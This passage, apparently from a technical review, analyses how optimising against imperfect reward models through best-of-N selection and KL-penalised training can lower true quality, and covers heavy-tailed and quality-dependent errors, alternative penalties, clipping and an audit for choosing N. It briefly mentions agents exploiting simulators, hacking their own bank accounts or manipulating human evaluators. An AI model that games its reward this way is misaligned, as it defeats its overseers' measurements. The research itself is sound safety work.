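If the error and V are independent, selection is never worse on average than choosing at random. For any fixed error x, a candidate passes the threshold when V ≥ t − x, and conditioning on this can't lower the mean of V. Averaging over all errors preserves this, so E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V] at every threshold, and the same holds for best-of-N.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which law applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises harm here as the correlation between the two becoming negative among the highest scorers, so that further selection lowers the true value.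 The t errors in the table are harmful in this sense, since accuracy falls from 0.73 towards 0.50, but it never falls below 0.50. Selection can be worse than no selection only if the error depends on V. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal version that doesn't assume independence.

An unbiased proxy can still fail this way. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes errors that average zero at every value of V but still make selection worse than random. For example, let V be a standard Gaussian, and let the error X be 0 when V is positive and either |V|³ or −|V|³, with equal probability, when V is negative. An output with V = −3 then scores 24 or −30. If the threshold is 24, an output can pass only if V is at most −3 or at least 24, and the latter practically never happens. The selected outputs therefore have a mean V of about −3.3, and this mean falls without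 limit as the threshold rises.

Independence can matter even when the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard Gaussian V whose error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and unbiased at every V, so if it were also independent of V, their theorem would imply that the selected V grows without limit. But an output outside this range has no error, so it can pass a high threshold only if V itself is very high, which is much rarer than a large error inside the range. Nearly all selected outputs therefore have V between −1 and 1. The paper gives the limit of their mean V as 0, but it is 1, because an output with V near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass, and at high thresholds a slightly smaller Gaussian error is far more likely. The paper's conclusion that V stops growing still holds.

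A more natural kind of dependence is an error whose spread varies with quality. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ(v), and σ(v) is largest at a single value of V, then the best of N tends to that value. The reason is visible in the logarithm of the error's density at score u, which contains the terms

−u²/(2σ(v)²) + uv/σ(v)²

For large u, the first term dominates, and it depends on v only through the spread. The true value appears only in the second term. So if the worst outputs have the noisiest scores, strong selection yields the worst outputs, even though no tail is heavy.

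They checked this in simulations with V spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 and an error about seven times as wide for the worst outputs as for the best. In four of six settings, V had clearly fallen from its peak by N = 512. In the most extreme case it fell by 1.94, to below that of a random choice. When they made the best outputs the noisiest instead, V was highest at the largest N in all six settings. In one of the settings where V fell, the proxy had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so ranking ordinary outputs well doesn't prevent this failure.

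The error may also be tied to particular outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates best-of-N exactly for a small set of outputs, where every quantity is bounded. A random output has an average true reward of 0.31. With one proxy, selection raises this to about 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10 as N grows, because a single overrated output wins increasingly often. With another proxy, which overrates an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start. Both results depend on which output has the highest score, so no tail index would have predicted them.

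### The objection to independence

Thomas and Kwa imagined sampling plans for AI alignment research and keeping those that human judges rate highly. Here V is a plan's quality and X is the judges' error. In their model, a plan chosen this way is better than a random one only if the tail of X isn't much heavier than that of V. Since they didn't know how heavy the tail of V is, they recommended making sure that X is light-tailed.

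A published review of the post praised it for applying mathematics to the problem but found its assumption of independence implausible. According to the reviewer, people worry about Goodhart's law mainly because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more artificial faces than real ones. An expert can normally judge a research proposal, but not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer didn't expect such failures to resemble independent noise at all.

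The authors had already conceded part of this, since they expected more complicated plans to have a wider range of effects and to be harder to evaluate, which makes both V and X more variable. Dependence between V and X can also help, as with formal proofs, which are easy to check when they are correct.

The objection limits the theorem about light-tailed errors more than the one about heavy-tailed errors. A light-tailed error guarantees a good result only if it is independent of V or depends on it in a harmless way. Other researchers saw strong optimisation lower true quality, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely reason. The theorem about heavy-tailed errors also assumes independence, so it can fail too, for instance if large errors occur only on good outputs. In both cases, dependence changes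 the result by changing how likely a very high score is at each level of V.

### Correct answers against incorrect ones

When answers are either correct or incorrect, one can drop the error term and compare the scores of the two groups directly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes best-of-N by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring incorrect one. Selection succeeds when the correct answer scores higher. If a fraction p of answers is correct, N draws contain about Np correct answers and N(1 − p) incorrect ones. Each group can have any score distribution, so this approach requires no assumption about independence.

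When the number of candidates N is large, the outcome depends on whether the correct or the incorrect answers have the heavier upper tail of scores. If both tails are power laws, the highest-scoring candidate is increasingly likely to come from the group with the smaller tail index as N grows. Selection can therefore keep improving even when the scores as a whole are heavy-tailed, provided that the heavy tail comes from the correct answers.

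The first step, from N = 1 to N = 2, depends on something else. It improves accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. Combining the two conditions gives four possible patterns:

| | Correct answers have the dominant tail | Incorrect answers have the dominant tail |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one | steady improvement | improvement, then decline to zero |
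| An incorrect answer usually outscores a correct one | decline, then improvement to 1 | steady decline |

Gaussian scores can produce all four patterns. Let correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect ones μ_w and σ_w. If μ_c > μ_w but σ_w > σ_c, accuracy first rises with the number of candidates because correct answers score higher on average, then falls towards zero because the wider spread of incorrect answers makes them more likely to have the highest score among many candidates. This is the case of noise whose size depends on V, with V taking only two values. Yano and colleagues report that incorrect answers often have the wider spread on real reward models.

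They also estimate where the contest turns. The largest of N standard Gaussian draws is roughly √(2 log N), so the two maxima are about equal when

μ_c + σ_c · √(2 log N) = μ_w + σ_w · √(2 log N)

which gives

N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

With a mean gap of 1 and spreads that differ by 0.25, the crossover N* is e^8, or about 3,000 candidates. With a difference of 0.5, it is e^2, or about 7. Because the exponent contains the squared ratio of the mean gap to the difference in spreads, small errors in the estimated spreads can change N* by orders of magnitude.

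Yano and colleagues describe N* as a rough scale for the point where incorrect answers catch up, and warn that it isn't exactly the N with the highest accuracy. In their own simulations the two agreed well. But they can be far apart, as an exact calculation shows for p = 1/2, a mean gap of 1 and σ_c = 1:

| σ_w | N* from the formula | Most accurate N | Accuracy at that N | N at which accuracy is back to 50% |
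|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | about 3,000 | about 30 | 74% | about 47,000 |
| 1.5 | about 7 | 5 | 65% | about 65 |

The formula comes close to the best N for σ_w = 1.5, but for σ_w = 1.25 it gives an N about a hundred times too large. In that case, a developer who drew 3,000 candidates would get an accuracy of 63% instead of 74%. Accuracy starts to decline so early because, above a score of about 2.8, answers with higher scores are less likely to be correct, and about one answer in 40 scores above that level. The highest of a few dozen scores is therefore often above it too, although the highest incorrect score doesn't typically exceed the highest correct one until N is in the tens of thousands.

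## Training against an imperfect reward with a penalty

Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the policy, usually with a KL penalty on how far it moves. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard objective, which in the notation used here is

E_π[U] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E_π is the mean over outputs drawn from the policy π, and β > 0 is the price of each nat of divergence (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). According to Liu and colleagues, the penalty stabilises training and keeps the policy from exploiting weaknesses of the reward model. Whether it can do this depends on the tail of U under the base policy.

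### The exponentially reweighted optimum

Let Z be the mean of e^(U/β) under the base policy. If Z is finite, we can define a new policy by

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for U(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

E_π[U] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The last divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. This policy multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. If one output scores 3 points more than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 20 at β = 1 and about 400 at β = 0.5.

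For a Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ, the reweighting shifts the mean up by σ²/β and costs σ²/(2β²) nats. A divergence of K nats therefore buys a gain of σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof that no policy can do better. For any s > 0, the gain is at most

K/s + sσ²/2

and choosing s = √(2K)/σ makes this equal to σ√(2K). Raising a standard Gaussian reward by 1.5 thus costs at least 1.5²/2, or about 1.1 nats.

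### A large gain for almost no divergence

With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can achieve the same gain with almost no KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is a policy with a mean reward above M and a KL divergence below ε.

The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high level t and a constant c, and let p = F̄(t) be the base policy's probability of a reward above t. Scale up the probabilities of all outputs with rewards above t so that they total c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. Within each group, the relative probabilities stay the same. If the base policy's mean reward is zero, moving a probability of about c/t to rewards above t raises the mean by at least about c. The divergence is

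(c/t) · log((c/t)/p) + (1 − c/t) · log((1 − c/t)/(1 − p))

The second term vanishes as t grows, and the first is at most (c/t) · log(1/F̄(t)) once t exceeds c. For a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the first term vanishes too. The exponential distribution is again the border between heavy and light tails: with mean 1, log(1/F̄(t)) equals t, and the sum of the two terms levels off at c nats.

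The table applies the construction to a Student t reward with ν = 3 and c = 1. The average reward above a high level t is about 1.5t, so the gain is about 1.5 in every row.

| Level t | Base probability above t | New probability above t | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10^−6 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^−9 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 × 10^−12 | 0.0001 | 0.0017 |

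Part of the difference from the Gaussian's 1.1 nats comes from scale, since this t distribution has a standard deviation of √3. But a Gaussian with the same standard deviation would still require 0.375 nats for the same gain. The gain can also be much larger than 1.5, since giving rewards above a million a total probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the mean by 150 and requires only about 0.003 nats.

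KL divergence stays small here because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. In the row for t = 100, the policy makes extreme outputs about 9,000 times as likely, but log 9,000 is only 9.1, and the policy produces these outputs only 1% of the time.

This policy does little to raise the true value. If V is a standard Gaussian under the base policy, the bound of Aouad and colleagues also applies to V, so a divergence of 0.0017 nats can change V's mean by at most 0.06, while the proxy rises by 1.5. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when V is light-tailed, its mean approaches its mean under the base policy as the divergence goes to zero. Neither argument assumes that the error is independent of V. If V is also heavy-tailed, a small divergence doesn't restrict its mean. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post that presents the same results, warns that V could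 even go to minus infinity.

A language model writes one token at a time, but its reward usually depends only on the finished answer. One can therefore reweight whole answers as above, then work out the next-token probabilities that produce the reweighted distribution. The divergence between the original and reweighted distributions over answers is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so a penalty calculated token by token is small too.

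### When no optimal policy exists

The formula for π* requires Z, the mean of e^(U/β), to be finite. For a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every β by the definition of a heavy tail, so the objective has no maximum.

If the reward U is capped at b, the best achievable value of the objective is β times the logarithm of the mean of e^(min(U, b)/β). When U is heavy-tailed, this value grows without limit as b rises. The policy that is optimal under each cap does at least as well on the uncapped reward, so the original objective is unbounded. This is true however large β is, so a developer can't restore an optimum by making the KL penalty stricter.

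Light tails don't guarantee an optimum either. For an exponential reward with mean 1, Z equals β/(β − 1) when β > 1, but when β ≤ 1 it is infinite and there is no optimum. A Gaussian or bounded reward has an optimum at every β.

### Independent error

Suppose that V and X are independent under the base policy and that Z is finite. The weight then splits into two factors:

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β)

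So V and X remain independent under π*, and the mean of V becomes

E[V · e^(V/β)] / E[e^(V/β)]

with both means taken under the base policy. The error has dropped out. This is the formula that gave the limit of selection for a bounded V, with 1/β in place of the error's decay rate λ. If half of all answers are correct and V is 1 for those and 0 for the rest, the optimal policy is correct 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 0.5. For a Gaussian V, the mean rises by σ_V²/β.

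Even an independent error reduces the gain in V, because part of the allowed divergence goes towards raising X. If V and X are Gaussian with equal variances, a divergence of K nats raises the average V by σ_V√K. A perfect proxy would raise it by σ_V√(2K), so the error reduces the gain by about 29%.

Kwa and colleagues state a theorem that if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V is unbounded, the optimal policy's mean V grows without limit as β goes to zero. Light tails in the usual sense aren't quite enough. If X is exponential with mean 1 and V is a standard Gaussian, the optimal policy's mean V is 1/β, which approaches 1 as β falls towards 1. Below β = 1 there is no optimal policy, and a policy can raise the proxy without limit through X alone. The theorem holds at every small β only if V and X both have tails lighter than every exponential, as Gaussian and bounded variables do.

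### Whether training finds these policies

The theorem about heavy tails only shows that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues describe the low-divergence policies as one of many families that score well. The dynamics of training determine which family it reaches. They think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow without limit, in which case V might grow too.

Extreme rewards also have to occur during training before the policy can learn from them. In the t example, 10 million outputs sampled from the base policy would include about 11 with rewards above 100 and almost certainly none above 10,000. In the discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a reader added that if such a rare reward were large enough to change the policy, it would be trivial to catch as an outlier. The authors conceded that they had been wrong to call the failure impossible to detect from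 the policy's actions, and changed the word to "difficult". They still worry about future training methods whose internal rewards people can't inspect, or that optimise well even in situations that never came up in training.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined also had a very different trade-off from the one in the table. The best input their search found for one of them was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by about 13 nats, while raising the mean reward by less than 0.03.

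They still expect the failure in some common set-ups, such as when developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. Suppose a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how large that error is. Making the error ten times larger multiplies the reward from exploitation by ten. With a tail index of 3, it also adds 3 · log 10, or 6.9, to the log-ratio of the outputs that exploit the error. If these are 1 in 10,000 outputs, the divergence rises by only about 0.0007 nats. Once exploitation supplies most of the reward, the policy gains more by giving up quality to allow larger errors than by exploiting less often.

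Another such set-up passes the mean reward through a function with a maximum before subtracting the penalty. Beyond some point, extra reward adds almost nothing to the objective, so the best policies reduce the divergence instead, which returns V to its base level.

These arguments matter only if the reward can reach extreme values. The post gives the example of an agent trained to maximise its expected wealth, whose best policy might include a tiny chance of hacking its own bank account. It also mentions agents that exploit physics simulators to obtain values thousands of times greater than normal. The theorem does not apply if the reward is always between −1 and 1, although other failures remain possible.

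### Overoptimisation in experiments

In practice, optimising too hard against a reward model often makes the true value rise and then fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this, using language models from the GPT-3 series. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true value, because human judgements were too expensive to collect at the necessary scale. They had the gold model label pairs of answers, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

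With d = √D_KL(π ‖ π₀), the gold score's gain over the base policy closely followed

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N

d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are fitted constants. The first formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second returns to zero at e times the distance of its peak, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still fitted.

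Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of β, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

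*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. With GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. Since these methods have no separate reward model, penalising a reward model's extreme scores could not have been the whole remedy. Penalising the length of answers didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

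Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They optimised by best-of-N and by exponential reweighting of 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, which approximates π* without training. The highest gold score grew roughly like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, though log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy.

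Their theory explains why extra divergence eventually stops helping. Comparisons reveal nothing about answers that appear in none of them, so the gain can't exceed that of picking the best of the compared answers. For independent Gaussian true rewards, it is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the divergence and p the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats. This bound explains a plateau in the gold score, but a fall needs a further cause.

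### Why the fall points to dependent error

Gao and colleagues note that an error independent of V can't explain the fall if V is Gaussian and the error is either Gaussian or confined to a small range, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. So either the error has a different distribution or it depends on V. They mainly attribute the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of the answers in its training data but not of much longer ones.

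A small example shows that dependence is sufficient even when every tail is Gaussian. Suppose half of all answers are correct (V = 1) and half incorrect (V = 0), and the error has a standard deviation of 1 on correct answers and 1.5 on incorrect ones. Averaging e^(X/β) over each group gives the odds that the optimal policy's answer is correct:

exp(1/β − 0.625/β²)

The policy is correct 60% of the time at β = 1.25, 50% at β = 0.625, and about 0.25% at β = 0.25. Relaxing the penalty improves accuracy at first, then severely reduces it. The same pattern occurred in best-of-N when incorrect answers were noisier.

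Kwa and colleagues also favour dependence, but acknowledge that the reward models in these experiments might have had heavier tails than the ones they tested. A gold score below the base policy's would be evidence for dependence, because an independent error can't cause one, either in selection or in a policy that favours higher-scoring outputs. The fitted formulas predict such scores at large divergences, but an extrapolated formula is weaker evidence than a measured score.

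The remedy depends on the explanation. If the problem is that the policy's outputs no longer resemble the proxy's training data, labeling those outputs addresses it directly. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times during training would add b · d · log k to the final gold score. They assume, without testing, that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add together.

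### Chi-squared and Rényi penalties

A different penalty can make rare, extreme outputs expensive. The chi-squared divergence is

D_χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. In the t example at t = 100, the ratio of about 9,000 applies to 1% of outputs, so the chi-squared divergence is about 91. At t = 10,000, it is about 9,070. The chi-squared penalty therefore grows as t increases, while the KL penalty shrinks.

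By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in mean reward satisfies

E_π[U] − E_π₀[U] ≤ σ_U · √(D_χ²(π ‖ π₀))

where σ_U is the standard deviation of U under the base policy. The bound is useful only if this standard deviation is finite. For a power law with tail index α, moving probability c/t above t costs a chi-squared divergence that grows like t^(α−2). It rises with t for α = 3, but for α = 1.5 it vanishes, and the old problem returns. Moving slightly more probability, t^(−0.9), then gives a gain that grows like t^0.1 while the divergence still shrinks like t^(−0.3).

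The Rényi divergence of order q > 1 extends this idea:

D_q(π ‖ π₀) = log( E_π₀[(π(y)/π₀(y))^q] ) / (q − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order q approaches KL divergence as q goes to 1, and at q = 2 it equals log(1 + D_χ²). It limits the gain only if the reward's moment of order q/(q − 1) is finite. For a power law, the tail index must therefore exceed 3 at q = 1.5, 2 at q = 2, 1.33 at q = 4 and 1.11 at q = 10. Any order above 1 works for lognormal and Weibull rewards, because all their moments are finite. As q goes to infinity, the penalty becomes a cap on the largest probability ratio, and only the mean reward has to be finite.

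Zhang and colleagues derive the optimal policy under a limit on the Rényi divergence. Except when the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring outputs, it is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · max(U(y) − τ, 0)^(1/(q−1))

where the limit determines the cutoff τ. At q = 2, an output 100 points above the cutoff gets 100 times the weight of one that is 1 point above it. Exponential reweighting at β = 1 would give it e^99 times the weight. The price is that outputs below the cutoff get no probability at all.

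They also prove a bound on the gain for rewards with sub-Weibull tails, which excludes power laws and lognormals. If s is the tail exponent and C the scale of the reward, the gain is at most

C · (2^(1/s) · (D_q + constant)^(1/s) + 2)

The bound stays above 2C even when the policy hasn't changed, so it rules out unlimited gains but gives no useful estimate of small ones.

More importantly, these bounds limit the proxy reward but don't guarantee any true value. At q = 2, drawing from the optimal policy is equivalent to picking a random threshold above τ, with higher thresholds less likely, and then drawing a random output that scores above that threshold. As the penalty weakens, τ rises and so do the thresholds. If the error is independent of V and heavy-tailed, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the selection theorem applies and the mean of V returns to its base level. Strong optimisation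 then doesn't improve the true value on average, even though the penalty prevents an unlimited proxy reward at a small divergence.

A strict chi-squared penalty gives a better result. Suppose we subtract β · D_χ² from the reward, and β is large enough that no output falls below the cutoff. The optimal policy then multiplies each probability by 1 + (U − E[U])/(2β), and the mean of V rises by

Cov(U, V) / (2β)

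So V improves whenever it is positively correlated with the proxy U under the base policy, even if the error depends on V. If the error is independent of V, V's share of the gain in U equals its share of the variance of U.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a preference-training method based on a chi-squared penalty and proves a bound on how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below a comparison policy's. The bound depends on how well the learned reward fits the data and how well the base policy covers the comparison policy's outputs. It also depends on the largest possible reward, so it does not apply to unbounded heavy-tailed rewards.

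Other safeguards need the same check. A reader of the post pointed to a proposal to penalise changes in the situations an agent reaches, since a small change in its actions can lead to very different situations. The heavy-tail problem remains if that penalty uses KL divergence. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, avoid it by capping the probability ratio of every action. If the cap is R, the new policy's expected loss is at most R times the base policy's for any non-negative loss, whatever the errors in the proxy.

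### Experiments with Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model and took the gold score from a stronger one. Since ordinary reward models tend to look light-tailed, they made the tail heavier by replacing each reward r with sign(r) · |r|^κ, for κ = 1, 6, 8 and 10. If r has Gaussian tails, the new reward has a Weibull tail with exponent 2/κ, which is 0.25 at κ = 8. They compared KL divergence with Rényi divergences of orders 2 to 10, with β = 1 throughout.

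With the KL penalty and κ above 1, the gold score rose and then collapsed while the proxy score kept rising. With the Rényi penalties, the gold score typically rose and levelled off. Adding Weibull noise to the reward instead produced the same pattern.

In a further experiment, the policy searched for strings of tokens that an 8-billion-parameter reward model would score too highly, even if the text was nonsense. The rewards had a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty than under the Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4. As before, a second reward model's score of the decoded text rose and then fell under the KL penalty but levelled off under the Rényi penalties.

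These results favour Rényi penalties, but the advantage may come from the strength of the penalty rather than its kind. For any given policy, the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so with β fixed at 1, raising the order also makes the penalty stricter. A stricter penalty keeps the policy closer to the base policy, which can prevent a collapse, as early stopping does. A fairer comparison would tune β separately for each order and compare the best gold scores. The gold scores also came from other reward models, which may share some of the proxy's errors.

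### Clipping and transforming the reward

Clipping the reward removes the heavy tail. If all rewards lie in a range of width w, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the base policy can increase the average reward by at most w · √(K/2). For rewards between −1 and 1 and a divergence of 0.0017 nats, the gain is at most 0.06, compared with 1.5 in the unclipped t example.

Clipping the reward gives weak protection when the ceiling is far above typical rewards. Suppose we clip the t-distributed reward at 100, which about one in 900,000 of the base policy's outputs reaches. At β = 10, exponential reweighting multiplies the relative probability of those outputs by about 22,000, so they make up about 2% of the optimal policy's outputs. Halving β to 5 raises the factor to about 485 million and the share to about 84%. An optimum exists in both cases, but at β = 5 its KL divergence from the base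 policy is about 13 nats.

A low ceiling on rewards discards information about large outcomes, which is harmful when those outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its rewards are clipped, the agent has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. For example, a trade that earns 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 200 with probability 0.01 has an average profit of about −1. Clipping its rewards to between −1 and 1 raises the average reward to 0.98, so training would favour a trade that loses money on average. Researchers routinely clip score changes in Atari games to the same range, and Kwa and colleagues consider this acceptable.

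Taking the logarithm of a positive reward is a smoother transformation and keeps more information. It gives a power-law reward an exponential tail, so the weight e^(log U/β) becomes U^(1/β). The mean of this weight is finite when 1/β is below the tail index α, so for α = 3 the KL-penalised optimum exists whenever β is above 1/3. The logarithm preserves the ranking of outputs, so best-of-N still chooses the same one. But training now maximises the average logarithm of the reward, so a guaranteed reward of 10 counts the same as an even chance of 1 or 100, which averages 50.5.

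Clipping the proxy or taking its logarithm does not correct an error that depends on V. If the proxy overrates long answers, and the longest ones still score highest after the transformation, training will continue to favour them.

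## Checking a reward model's tail and setting the number of candidates

A developer who plans to use best-of-N has to choose N for a particular policy, reward model and kind of task. The tail of the scores is easy to measure because it takes only outputs and their scores. Checking whether the highest-scoring answers are also good takes more work, since someone has to label them, but it matters far more for the choice of N.

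### Measured tails of reward-model scores

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences that Llama 7B-chat had written.

The small model's scores on random tokens looked approximately Gaussian, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. For Starling's scores on Llama's text, the quantile plot against an exponential bent downwards, and the Hill plot never levelled off as it would for a power law. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier on the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail. A directed search for high-scoring inputs found no sign of heavy tails.

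A sample of 16,000 is large enough to check the tail for best-of-N. An output type that never appeared in 16,000 draws probably has a frequency below 3 in 16,000, so with N = 100 it could be selected at most about 2% of the time. The choice of text is a bigger weakness, because Llama's sequences each began with five random tokens and weren't answers to real prompts. The tail could look different on the prompts a developer cares about.

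Zhang and colleagues later cited Kwa and colleagues when listing reward-model scores among the heavy-tailed quantities in machine learning, although these measurements are mostly evidence against heavy tails.

Yano and colleagues fitted several distributions to the scores of answers to each of a set of real problems, and checked the fits with the Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to the tails. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, a Gaussian passed the test on 45% of the problems for correct answers, and a Student t on 44%. A skew-normal distribution, which is a lopsided Gaussian with light tails, passed on 65%. For incorrect answers, the three figures were 23%, 27% and 43%. Allowing heavier tails therefore hardly improved the fit, but allowing asymmetry improved it considerably.

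### From light-tailed scores to light-tailed errors

If the error X is independent of the true value V, a light-tailed score U implies that large positive errors are light-tailed too. For any constant c,

P(U > x) ≥ P(X > x + c) · P(V > −c)

because U exceeds x whenever X exceeds x + c and V exceeds −c. If X had a heavy right tail, U would therefore have one as well.

If V and X aren't independent, a very low V can cancel out a very large X. Suppose a rare answer has a true value V of −1,000, but the reward model gives it an ordinary score U of 1. The error X is 1,001, but it doesn't show up in the distribution of scores. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that V and X could both be heavy-tailed while U is light-tailed, but they consider this unusual and don't expect it in practice. Best-of-N also wouldn't favour such an answer, since its score is ordinary.

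A more serious limitation is that best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Replacing every score U with e^U turns a light-tailed Gaussian distribution into a heavy-tailed lognormal one but leaves every selection the same. A tail index of the scores therefore can't determine on its own whether best-of-N will fail. Determining that requires comparing the ranking with the true value.

### Which ranks best-of-N selects from

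Suppose we give each answer a quantile u between 0 and 1, the fraction of answers to the same prompt that score lower. The best of N answers has a quantile below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. With N = 64, the winner comes from above the 99th percentile with probability

1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 0.47

so about half of all selections come from the top 1% of answers. With N = 4, only about 4% do. A reward model that misjudges only this top 1% can therefore lose at most 4 percentage points of accuracy at N = 4, but up to 47 points at N = 64. Its average accuracy over all answers would barely reveal the problem.

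Let Q(u) be the mean true value of answers at quantile u. Gui and colleagues show that the gain from one more candidate is

∫ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u)

The weight u^N · (1 − u) is the probability that the first N candidates all fall below u and the next one falls above it, in which case the extra candidate changes the outcome. The weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of going from 64 to 65 candidates depends mainly on how Q changes around the 98.5th percentile.

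If Q never falls, a larger N never hurts. Gui and colleagues also prove that the best-of-N curve can't have more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the developer can stop at the first N where another candidate doesn't help, because no larger N will do better.

### The audit, step by step

The audit of Gui and colleagues estimates this curve from labelled answers. It works as follows.

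1. Collect several hundred prompts like the ones in the intended use, and draw K answers to each from the policy that will generate the candidates. K must be at least as large as the largest N under consideration.
2. Label every answer for correctness or quality, and score it with the reward model in exactly the format that the final system will use.
3. Rank the answers to each prompt from lowest score to highest, and average the labels at each rank over all prompts. If several answers have the same score, give each of them the group's average label.
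4. Subtract the average over all ranks from the average over the top few. If this tail excess is negative, the highest-scoring answers are worse than randomly chosen ones.
5. Calculate the accuracy of best-of-N for every N up to K.
6. Choose a cap on N using half of the prompts, and measure its benefit on the other half. Then swap the halves and repeat.

Step 5 needs no simulation. If c_j is the average label at rank j, with rank K the highest, the expected accuracy is

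A(N) = Σ c_j · C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the sum runs from j = N to K. The answer at rank j wins if the other N − 1 candidates all come from the j − 1 answers below it.

For example, suppose K = 4 and the average accuracy at the four ranks, from lowest score to highest, is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. A random answer is then correct half the time. For N = 2, the top rank has the higher score in three of the six possible pairs, the second in two and the third in one, so the accuracy is (3 · 0.5 + 2 · 0.8 + 0.5)/6 = 0.60. It falls to 0.575 for N = 3 and to 0.50 for N = 4. The best cap is therefore 2, even though accuracy rises with score over the three lowest ranks.

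Splitting the prompts matters because which N scores best on a sample depends partly on luck. Even if accuracy doesn't change with N, some N will score highest on the sample, and its apparent advantage will disappear on new prompts.

The number of top ranks in step 4 should match the planned N. The top four of 32 answers are the top eighth, which mostly affects selections at N ≈ 8. Checking N = 64 requires well over 64 answers per prompt. Using 500 prompts with 256 answers each would require 128,000 labels, which is feasible if a program can check the answers but usually impractical if people have to.

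A pool of K candidates cannot show how accuracy changes when N exceeds K. Even if accuracy is still rising at N = K, a defect in the top fraction of a per cent could reverse the trend at larger N, so the audit does not justify extrapolating the curve.

### Tests on synthetic scores

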